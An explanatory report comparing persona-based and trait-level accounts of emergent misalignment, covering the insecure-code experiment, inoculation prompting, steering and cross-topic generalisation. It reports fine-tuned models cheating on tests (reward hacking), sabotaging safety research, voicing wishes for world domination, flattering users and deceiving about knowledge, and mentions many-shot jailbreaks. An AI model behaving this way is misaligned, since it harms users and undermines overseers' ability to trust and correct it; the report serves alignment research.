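# Whether fine-tuned traits spread in language models through personas or independently of them

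## Traits, personas and narrow fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies that turn such models into products train them further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, and this training sometimes changes behaviour the examples didn't cover. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained a model to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ten quick ways to get money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

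Researchers explain this kind of spread in two ways. On the persona-mediated view, training changes which character the model plays, or what that character is like, and this change causes the new behaviour in other contexts. On the trait-level view, training strengthens a general disposition, such as a readiness to harm or to flatter, that appears whichever character the model is playing. Distinguishing these views requires terms that the literature uses inconsistently.

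### How a text predictor comes to play the Assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers give the model the opening of a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next piece of text better. Much of that text describes people or records them talking, so predicting it well requires some grasp of what they want and believe. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing himself. A plausible continuation has to keep track of both characters' aims. Marks et al. liken the pre-trained model to an author with a large stock of characters.

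Developers can make such a model act as a chatbot by formatting the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", putting the question in the user's turn and letting the model write the Assistant's. In 2021 a group at Anthropic did this without extra training. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question, and the model continued in the same style. Developers now add post-training, in which they adjust the model's parameters on many such dialogues to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and less harmful. In the format of the text, at least, the Assistant is a character whose lines the model writes. Marks and colleagues distinguish strictly between this character and the network that writes it, and are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the character explains.

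Fine-tuning is any training that comes after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Narrow fine-tuning further trains a finished chat model on examples of one limited behaviour, such as giving reckless medical advice.

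A system prompt is text that a chatbot's operator places before the user's first message, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or an instruction to talk like a pirate. Unlike fine-tuning, it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it can still change behaviour a great deal. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, a set of harmful requests. It accepted none of them without a system prompt, but 76.1% when a system prompt told it to accept. Fine-tuning examples often share the same system prompt, and that shared text is the training context.

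Unless instructed to play another character, a chat model plays its default persona, the Assistant. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe models that are normally helpful and professional but start to amplify a user's delusions or take on an evil alter ego. They ask whether another character has replaced the Assistant in these cases.

### Traits and personas

A trait is a disposition to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as rudeness or sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A persona is the model's representation of a particular character. It includes many traits, as well as attributes that are not traits, such as a profession or a way of talking.

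If training makes a chat model rude, the rudeness alone doesn't show whether the model has adopted a new persona or kept its usual Assistant persona with worse manners. A new persona could be a thriller villain, who also lies, schemes and doesn't care who dies, or a rude waiter who is otherwise law-abiding. To tell these possibilities apart, one would have to check which other traits appeared with the rudeness, or ask the model to play a patient schoolteacher and see whether the teacher is rude too.

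Many papers use "persona" for what this report would call a single trait. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that can be described briefly, and its examples are "unsafe" and "sycophantic". It measures how often a model gives unsafe answers on the topic of its training and how often on other topics. This shows how far one trait spreads, and the result could hold whether or not a character spreads with it. The meaning of "persona" can shift even within a paper. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) quotes a definition of a persona as a consistent "quality" of a model's responses, and a few lines later describes personas as characters that a model learns to simulate. Readers therefore need to check what a paper measured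 before taking a claim like "the unsafe persona generalises" as evidence that traits spread through personas or independently of them.

### The insecure-code experiment

Most of this research starts from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the Assistant did not warn them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up involving some of the original team).

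The researchers then gave the model prompts unrelated to programming. They asked how to make a quick buck and what it would do as ruler of the world, and they told it they were bored. In some answers, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice, or expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning on harmful or faulty examples. A comparison model trained on secure code did not show the effect. On the researchers' questions, neither did a model trained on examples in which users asked for the insecure code for educational purposes.

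The rate of misaligned answers depends a good deal on which questions are counted. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% on eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The 6% is the better guide to how the model answers questions that were not selected for their results. Even on the eight selected questions, 80% of answers did not count as misaligned, so the training had not simply replaced the Assistant with a villain who answers every question in character.

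These percentages also depend on the judge, which is usually a second language model working from written criteria. Wang and colleagues used stricter criteria than the original team. They counted malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not answers that only expressed a desire for more power. Schreiber and Goldstein had two judge models score the same 100 completions and found only moderate agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly, and it is safer to compare models that the same judge scored on the same questions.

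Wang and colleagues have since reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and extended it to bad advice in several fields and to reinforcement learning. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four large models on the insecure code, and alignment scores fell from around 90 out of 100 to between 42 and 68. Smaller models often don't show the effect. Of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

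Both views can explain the original result. A malicious character might write insecure code that nobody asked for, so the training may have made the Assistant more like such a character. Writing that code also harms the person the Assistant is supposed to help, so the training may have strengthened a readiness to harm that isn't tied to any particular character. Both views predict cruel answers in the standard evaluation, because the Assistant gives the answers there, as it did in the training examples.

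### Activations, directions and features

Some researchers have looked for more evidence inside the model. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Qwen3-235B, one of the models that Costa and Vicente examined, has 94 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers.

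One can treat such a list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of changes to the numbers, much as north-east is a fixed mixture of north and east. Some directions match things people have words for. To find a direction for unsafe advice, Mukherjee and colleagues took the average activations for a model's unsafe answers to medical questions and subtracted the average for safe answers to the same questions. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, scaled to length one, the dot product *h·v* measures how far the current state lies along *v*, and researchers can follow that number as the model writes. A trait direction is one that tracks a trait in this way and can also produce it.

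Subtracting averages works only if researchers know beforehand what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions that researchers interpret afterwards. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few components from a very large set. Each component, called a feature, has its own direction. The autoencoder that Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's middle layer has 2.1 million features. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. For example, they gave the name "toxic persona" to one that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. These names are interpretations, and another reader might choose different ones.

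A direction may correlate with a behaviour without helping to cause it. To test for causation, researchers use steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*. A positive α pushes the model towards whatever the direction represents, and a negative α pushes it away. Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, so Wang and colleagues limited the strength to keep incoherent answers to at most a tenth of the total. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument" compared with the subtler changes that fine-tuning makes.

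Ablation instead removes the direction *v* from the state *h* by replacing *h* with *h − (h·v)v*. The state then no longer varies along *v*, and its components orthogonal to *v* are unchanged. Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour. If ablation eliminates the behaviour and leaves the model otherwise competent, that is evidence that the behaviour depended on the direction. A failed ablation is harder to interpret, because a model that can produce the behaviour in several ways may keep it after losing one of them.

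The term "persona" is even more confusing here, because several papers call these directions persona vectors. According to Marks and colleagues, the persona vectors in 2025 work by Chen and others represent evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, which are traits. Zhao and colleagues use the same term for the model's average activations over 10,000 web passages that all follow one particular system prompt. That average reflects everything the prompt sets up, so it is closer to a whole character, though it may also include features of the prompt unrelated to character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* more clearly calls the directions "trait vectors" and uses "persona" for the character the model is playing when researchers extract them.

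Better names would still leave it unclear what steering changes. If steering makes the Assistant cruel, the added direction may have increased cruelty in an otherwise unchanged character, or it may have brought out a cruel character with many other traits. Fine-tuning raises the same problem, so the experiments have to determine whether a trait that spreads beyond its training data does so as part of a character or independently of one.

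## The view that traits spread through personas

The most developed version of the persona-mediated view is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026. They claim no originality for its ideas and credit earlier writers, including the pseudonymous bloggers janus and nostalgebraist. "Simulators" (2022), by janus, treats a language model as an engine that can run many characters without being any one of them. "the void" (2025), by nostalgebraist, is about the Assistant as a character.

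### The persona selection model

According to Marks et al., pre-training teaches a language model a probability distribution over characters, including different versions of the Assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training shifts this distribution. Each training example, an input *x* paired with a response *y*, raises the probability of characters who would have answered *x* with *y* and lowers the probability of the rest. Because the result is still a distribution, the Assistant can differ from one answer to the next, and text in the conversation can shift the distribution again. Marks et al. explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. When a user fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys every request. On this view, one should predict what a chatbot will do by asking what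 the Assistant would do.

Marks et al. do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character who stays the same in every context. They also allow that the model can play the character badly or drop it altogether. For example, when a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replied with the rest of a Python script. They further allow that post-training can teach the model skills that no character in the pre-training text had, such as the syntax for calling a software tool. Each of these exemptions is reasonable, but together they leave few single observations that could refute their account.

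Marks et al. expect training to work through characters mainly because pre-training has already supplied many of them. Post-training, they argue, calls for replies that a helpful, knowledgeable person might plausibly give, and adapting an existing character is a simpler way to produce these than learning a new kind of goal-directed behaviour from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates. They also point to behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie.

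The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas more loosely, as "collections of correlated propensities". If people who insult strangers in the pre-training text also tend to lie, training a model to insult strangers should make it lie more. Such a collection doesn't need a biography or a voice. One of the Center's examples is a toy experiment by Fabien Roger, in which a first round of training gave a model a "persona" that wrote certain passwords. Fine-tuning the model to output some of those passwords then led it to output the others too.

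This looser definition makes the persona-mediated view easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A general readiness to harm is also a collection of correlated propensities, so the trait-level view could count as a version of the persona-mediated one. The two views differ only if a persona is a character whose traits belong together because one person has them.

### Training examples as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift that one training example should produce. Given the prompt *x*, there are two ways to write the probability that a certain character is speaking and answers *y*:

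P(persona | *x*, *y*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona | *x*)

P(*y* | *x*) is the same for every character, so dividing by it doesn't affect how the characters compare. If the prompt alone also reveals nothing about who is answering, P(persona | *x*) is just P(persona), and

P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona).

In words, a character's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely that character was to give the response.

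Suppose a model considers three possible Assistants: a helper, a saboteur who wants to harm users, and a joker who doesn't take the job seriously. A training example shows the Assistant writing insecure code that the user didn't ask for. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Character | Before the example | Chance of writing the code | Product | After the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
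| Helper | 95% | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 31% |
| Saboteur | 3% | 0.5 | 0.0150 | 49% |
| Joker | 2% | 0.3 | 0.0060 | 20% |

The products add up to 0.0305, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The saboteur was unlikely at first but is now the most likely character. On this view, emergent misalignment happens because a saboteur does other things besides writing bad code. The examples raised the probability of a character who might wish harm on humanity, even though they never showed the Assistant doing so.

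Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, say to teach a security class. The helper, the saboteur and the joker would all write it. If all three are equally likely to comply, the same code is not evidence of which one wrote it, so the probabilities stay at 95%, 3% and 2%.

The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. Suppose we add a fourth character, a careless programmer who means no harm, and start with 75% for the helper, 20% for the careless programmer, 3% for the saboteur and 2% for the joker. If the careless programmer writes insecure code with probability 0.3, one example raises that character to 68% and the saboteur to only 17%. The language model should then mostly become a worse programmer. The saboteur's probability still rises, because any character becomes more probable if it was more likely than average to give the response. The persona selection model therefore predicts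 the direction of a change better than its size. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and a defender of the model could fit many different outcomes by choosing them after seeing the result.

Taken literally, the formula also predicts too much misalignment. Two independent examples like the one in the table would raise the saboteur's probability to 80% and lower the helper's to 1%, and 6,000 would lower the helper's to almost zero. Yet after 6,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the preregistered questions. This may be partly because saboteurs have reasons to answer most questions harmlessly. The model might also have learned an Assistant persona who is malicious about code but decent about everything else. Marks et al. themselves judge it "somewhat too strong", given what researchers have observed, to say that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model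 on new evidence.

### Inoculation prompting

The security class matches the educational control in the insecure-code experiment, and that control didn't produce broad misalignment. In October 2025, two groups published a general method that works the same way. Researchers add a sentence to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour or describes it, and leave the sentence out when they test the model. The groups discovered that they were working on the same idea, and both called it inoculation prompting.

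In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) started with a simple case. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. When every training example had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered test questions in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

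They then used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One was the insecure code, and another contained examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task). The third was new and contained nothing harmful. In it, the Assistant expressed odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The same inoculation prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", substantially reduced misaligned answers for all three. The models still showed the narrow behaviour from their training, even without the prompt.

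Tan et al. found that this effect depends on what the training prompt says, not just on its differing from the test prompt. With the insecure-code data, a prompt telling the model that its code often has a subtle error worked. A placebo prompt with similar wording but no mention of errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. The description also has to fit the data. In another dataset, 6,000 examples of insecure code had a special string in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code did not. On this dataset, the plain "malicious, evil" prompt was much less effective, whereas a prompt describing an assistant who is evil only when an unusual token appears worked well.

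Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on smaller open models, and put the instruction in the user's message instead of the system prompt. Their four datasets each taught something useful along with something unwanted:

- Qwen 2 7B learned to solve programming problems from solutions that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, although every solution in its training data was a cheat.
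- Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the misleading pattern had cost.
- Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user proposed an answer, the answer was always right, and the model praised the user. Most prompts that told the model the user was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later.
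- Qwen 2 7B learned to write persuasive replies to Reddit posts from replies that were also toxic. Four of the five prompts reduced harassment compared with adding a safety instruction only at test time.

Anthropic has seen the same pattern in Claude. Marks et al. report that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, Claude no longer expressed this desire. Marks et al. compare this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

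The request to cheat fits the worked example, since a helpful character would also do as the user asked. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" changes P(persona | *x*), the factor that the simplified formula dropped, rather than asking for insecure code. If the prompt alone raises the saboteur's probability to 98%, a piece of insecure code can only raise it to about 99%, so the model has little left to learn about who is speaking. Tan et al. give a similar explanation, suggesting that the model detects malign intent in the data and that the prompt accounts for that intent.

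Neither group eliminated the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could still bring out broad misalignment in their inoculated models. One was a single sentence, reported as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. The result is surprising with either wording, because neither tells the model to be evil or appeared in training. Models trained on the educational version of the insecure code behaved similarly. In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues repeated the "malicious, evil" training with GPT-4.1 and compared the inoculated model with the original model and one trained on secure code. The inoculated model was misaligned under various system prompts, including a benign one. A low rate of misalignment in the standard test therefore doesn't show that inoculation kept the model from learning the behaviour.

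### A simpler explanation of inoculation

Inoculation can also be explained without characters. Training changes a model when its output differs from the examples. If a prompt already makes the model flatter users, training on examples of flattery changes it little. Tan et al. also propose this explanation. They argue that inoculation makes the data "less surprising" and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior across all contexts.

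Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. Let *T*₀ be how strongly the original model shows a trait under an ordinary prompt, *T*ₛ how strongly it shows the trait under the inoculation prompt, and *T*\* the level in the training data. Assume that training brings the model all the way to *T*\* in the training context. The change there is *T*\* − *T*ₛ. If a fraction *k* of that change carries over to ordinary prompts, the trained model will show the trait at the level

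*T*₀ + *k*(*T*\* − *T*ₛ).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery, the training data scores 80, and *k* is 0.9. If an inoculation prompt raises the model's score to 70, the gap to the data is 10, and after training the model scores 19 under ordinary prompts. Without the inoculation prompt, it would score 80. If the prompt raised the score to 90, above the data's score, training would lower the model's score under ordinary prompts to 1.

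Wichers et al. tested the formula by training GPT-4.1 mini to write responses with two traits. They saw a case of overshooting, and *k* was close to 1 across eight traits and four combinations of data and prompt. Inoculating against brevity left the model almost as playful as ordinary training did. But when the data was empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. They attribute this to the prompt bringing out both traits, since playful responses tend to be empathetic too. So even an explanation of inoculation that doesn't involve characters requires knowing which traits occur together.

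The formula also predicts that prompts which bring out more of the unwanted behaviour before training will suppress it better afterwards. Wichers et al. found correlations of 0.57 for cheating in Mixtral (another open model), 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. The persona selection model makes much the same prediction, so these results do not count against it. If a prompt makes a response almost certain, every character with a real chance of being the speaker must be almost certain to give it, so training on that response barely changes how likely each character is relative to the others.

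A response can be surprising without being evidence for one character over another, so the two explanations can be tested against each other to some extent. Suppose the helper, the saboteur and the joker each have a 1% chance of giving a response. The response is very surprising, so the simpler explanation predicts that training on it will change the model a lot. But all three characters are equally likely to give it, so the persona selection model predicts no change of character.

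Two of Wichers et al.'s results look like this case. None of their prompts got the original Qwen 2 7B to cheat, yet the prompts still inoculated it. With Mixtral, a worked example of cheating in the prompt had no effect on the original model's behaviour but inoculated well. However, the measurements are too coarse to settle the matter. A prompt could make a particular cheat a thousand times more likely, enough to make the training data less surprising, and still produce no cheating in a small sample. Wichers et al. also think that Qwen did not follow the instructions because it had not been trained to follow any. If so, it is unclear why the model would treat the cheating as something the user had asked for, as the persona explanation requires.

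Other results each count against one explanation without clearly supporting the other. Three prompts brought out a lot of sycophancy in Gemma but did not work very well as inoculation, contrary to the formula. Another result in Gemma is hard for the persona explanation to account for. One prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective, although it's hard to see how this changes the Assistant's character.

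The praise in Gemma's training data is more informative because it was the main sign of a fawning character. The user was always right in those examples, so agreeing was honest. When Wichers et al. trained the model with prompts that asked for praise, it praised users less but agreed with wrong answers at least as often as before. If false agreement had come from a fawning character, giving the model another reason for the praise should have reduced false agreement too. At least in this small model, false agreement looks more like a separate habit of calling the user correct.

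The restaurant reviews show that inoculation doesn't need characters. Scoring a review highly because it mentions ambiance is hardly a personality trait, but inoculation worked on it, and the correlation with the formula's prediction was the strongest of all. The success of inoculation is therefore weak evidence for the persona-mediated view. The odd tastes in art and music are better evidence. Those answers contain no malice, so the formula doesn't predict an increase in malice, while a character with perverse tastes might well have other unpleasant traits. But someone who holds the trait-level view could reply that the model learned a general contrariness from the data.

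No result clearly distinguishes between the two explanations of inoculation. A better test would use prompts that make the training responses equally probable, some by giving an innocent reason for them and others by describing the speaker as evil, and then compare which traits spread.

### Archaic bird names

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained a model to use archaic names for birds. According to Marks and colleagues, such a model can then answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states. The behaviour that spread was harmless and not closely related to the training.

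The number of states is unrelated to birds, but a writer of the period would both use the old bird names and believe the country had 38 states, as it did from 1876 to 1889. In terms of the formula, a 19th-century writer is much more likely than a modern one to use the old names, so the examples raise the probability that the Assistant is such a writer and has that writer's beliefs. A disposition to use old-fashioned words would explain a quaint style, but not a wrong answer about the number of states.

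This result tests the persona selection model more strictly than the insecure code result does. Most people who write insecure code are not malicious, so the persona selection model could also have explained a language model that merely became careless. It would have had more trouble explaining a language model that was trained on archaic bird names and answered as if it were the present day. Still, the result doesn't require a full persona. The language model may have changed only its assumption about the date, which could alter its answers about the United States without giving it a temperament. Evidence for a full persona would have to include traits that the date alone doesn't predict, and Marks et al. mention none. They also don't say how often the language model answered this way.

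In another experiment, the same group trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like the evil Terminator. This result is harder to explain by a single trait, because strengthening a protective disposition would not make the model act like the evil one.

### Selection and binding

The persona-mediated view often combines two independent claims. The first, persona selection, is that fine-tuning raises the probability of a character the model already learned in pre-training. The second is that fine-tuning produces persona-bound traits, which belong to one kind of character and appear only when such a character is active.

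Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code has turned the Assistant into a saboteur, and someone then asks the model to play a kind nurse. If malice is bound to the saboteur, the nurse should be as kind as before. But the same training might also have made every character somewhat more malicious. In that case, fine-tuning would still have selected a known character for the Assistant, but the malice would not be bound to that character.

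Binding can also occur without selection. A developer could train a model to flatter users whenever it plays a pirate. If the model then flatters users only when playing a pirate, the flattery is persona-bound, even though no pirate in the pre-training text was known for flattery. The training has changed the pirate character without changing how likely the model is to play it.

Most of the evidence for the persona selection model concerns which persona training selects. Only the Assistant answers in the standard tests for emergent misalignment. These tests can show that it has acquired several new traits that fit together, but not whether another character would have the same traits. The experiment with archaic bird names has the same limitation. It shows that the Assistant now places itself in the 19th century, but it doesn't test whether a character from the year 2200 would also say that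 the United States has 38 states.

Inoculation comes closer to testing whether a trait is bound to a persona, because the training examples include a prompt that describes a particular kind of character. If the model attached the harmful behaviour to the "malicious, evil assistant", it should show that behaviour when prompted to be that character and not otherwise. Harmful behaviour under that prompt would be weak evidence, since the prompt itself asks for malice, as Dubiński and colleagues point out. But their inoculated model was also misaligned under a benign system prompt. The model may have attached the behaviour partly to other features of the training context, such as the presence of a system prompt. A trait that appears only in certain contexts is therefore not necessarily bound to a persona.

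### How much the persona explains

Marks et al. are confident that the Assistant's character is an important part of how current chatbots behave. They are less sure how completely it explains that behavior, and whether it will remain a good explanation.

They describe a range of possibilities for how completely personas explain a model's behaviour. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant, and everything goal-directed in its behaviour comes from the character. At the other, the network has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. They illustrate this with a model that knows two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to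 play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who truthfully denies knowing, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the chatbot as a whole would be deceptive although neither character was, and studying the characters one by one would not reveal the deception.

Marks et al. are unsure whether the persona selection model will still hold as post-training grows. If characters come from pre-training, longer and more intensive post-training could produce behaviour that resembles no character in the original text. They report that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seem to have acquired new abilities rather than merely drawing on old ones. But they did not find that the persona selection model became a worse guide during 2025, when developers expanded post-training substantially. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly thinks its account fits training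 in following instructions better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A commenter on its post argues that the picture of a model as a neutral simulator already no longer fits current systems closely, because reinforcement learning lets a model see the results of its own actions, which pushes it towards one central character that it treats as itself.

Marks et al. also report their own experiment, which complicates this view. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude prefers, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, the fine-tuned model consistently favoured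 the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while the pre-trained model it was built from typically gave heads and tails about equal probability.

The Assistant's preferences affected the text here even though the user was speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that this could be "persona leakage", in which training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, perhaps including what other characters say. On this account, the traits still come from the Assistant but are not confined to it. If leakage is strong, a trait trained into the Assistant will also appear in the nurse and the pirate, as the trait-level view predicts.

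## The view that traits spread independently of personas

A language model uses the same parameters to write every character's lines. If fine-tuning changes those parameters so that the Assistant gives reckless financial advice, the change may also affect other characters and other topics. On the trait-level view, it normally does, because training has much the same effect as adding a fixed amount of one trait direction to the model's activations, whichever character is speaking. Marks and colleagues treat leakage from the Assistant into other characters as a complication, but on the trait-level view it is how traits spread.

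The trait-level view has no founding statement comparable to the persona selection model. Giordani (2025) comes close to holding it in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, arguing that one shared dimension of a model's activations governs how well it behaves across many subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) are also sympathetic in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They suspect that talk of personas is "more high level and correlational than mechanistic", and describe fine-tuning as a push along directions set by the training responses. Most of the other evidence comes from researchers who were studying something else and don't take a side.

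### Why a general change might be easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice could fit the data by becoming more likely to give harmful advice on any subject, or only about money. The narrow solution needs an extra mechanism that recognises financial questions and switches the behaviour on. Training doesn't reward that mechanism, because the data contains no questions on other subjects, such as cooking or medicine, where harmful advice would increase the loss. If the model already has a direction for harmful advice, moving along it may be the simplest way to fit the data.

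Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution directly. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution was much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if it fits the data with only a small change to the model, and stable if it still fits after small disturbances to the parameters.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a less harmful solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice repeatedly with different learning schedules, which set the size of each training step. Some schedules periodically increased the step size again, which might move a model from one solution to another. They searched for pairs of runs in which one model fitted the financial data better than the other but also behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest gap they found was small, and it shrank as they added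 evaluation questions, as noise would.

This search only weakly supports the ease-of-learning argument. It covered one model and one dataset, and no learning schedule rewards a model for behaving well outside finance. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their runs may have reached several different solutions, all broadly misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misalignment appears late, after the model has learned most of the task. This is a problem for the argument, because if the general solution were easier in every sense, broad misalignment should appear at least as early as the trained behaviour. In one of their runs, stopping training at step 8 preserved both task performance and alignment. When a model couldn't fully learn the task without becoming misaligned, stopping after 75% to 87% of the progress still left it aligned.

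Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, saw a similar order in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They trained models on secure or insecure code and tested them every ten steps. The two groups differed on the coding task before step 40, but on misalignment only from about step 40 onwards. Because the models kept improving at the task after that point, Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early would be a useful remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein disagree, but both results suggest that a model can learn much of the narrow behaviour before it becomes broadly misaligned. Ease of learning may therefore describe the result of long training better than the order in which a model learns.

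The general solution also affects behavior more in some contexts than in others. After the same fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues' harmlessness scores could range from 73 out of 100 on one question to 99 on another. The model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of this variation. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, it gave misaligned answers most often to questions that imitated the format of the training data. These results are compatible with the trait-level view only if the disposition acts more strongly in contexts that resemble the training.

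A bigger problem is that the persona-mediated view also predicts that the general solution will be easy to learn. In pre-training text, people who knowingly give ruinous financial advice probably tend to lie and disregard others in other ways too. If the model has learned such a character, making that character more probable is a single small change. Someone who is reckless about money but scrupulous about everything else is rarer in text, so the model might have to construct that character during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result that fits this reply: training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated facts. They take this to suggest a shift towards a broadly "truthful" persona.

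The general direction may thus be easy to learn because pre-training has already tied the traits along it to a character. Measuring how easily it is learned cannot show whether that tie is the reason. The ease-of-learning argument explains why a trait should spread to new subjects, but gives no reason to expect the trait in a character who previously lacked it.

### A line from one subject to another

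If training strengthens one general disposition, the rate at which a model shows a trait on the subject it was trained on should predict the rate on other subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with five models from four families, including Falcon Mamba, which doesn't use the transformer design of most language models. They trained the models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and tested them on those subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. They did the same with sycophantic answers to legal and medical questions. They also varied the learning rate for all five models, and the amount of data and length of training for Qwen2.5-14B only. The resulting models had learned the trait to very different degrees.

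The two rates are related by a straight line once both have been put through the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. This converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The relation is

Φ⁻¹(rate on a new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

where α and β are constants for a given pair of subjects. With the invented values α = −1 and β = 0.5, it gives these rates:

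| Unsafe answers on medicine | After the transform | Predicted value for home repairs | Unsafe answers on home repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.5 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 16% |
| 84% | 1 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 98% | 2 | 0 | 50% |

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line per pair of subjects to all five models together. In 14 such fits, the line explained at least 90% of the variation. The prediction was less accurate for models left out of the fit. For those models, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation on unsafe advice and 94% on sycophancy. OLMo-3-7B was a clear exception on one pair. When the researchers trained it on extreme sports and tested it on medicine, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

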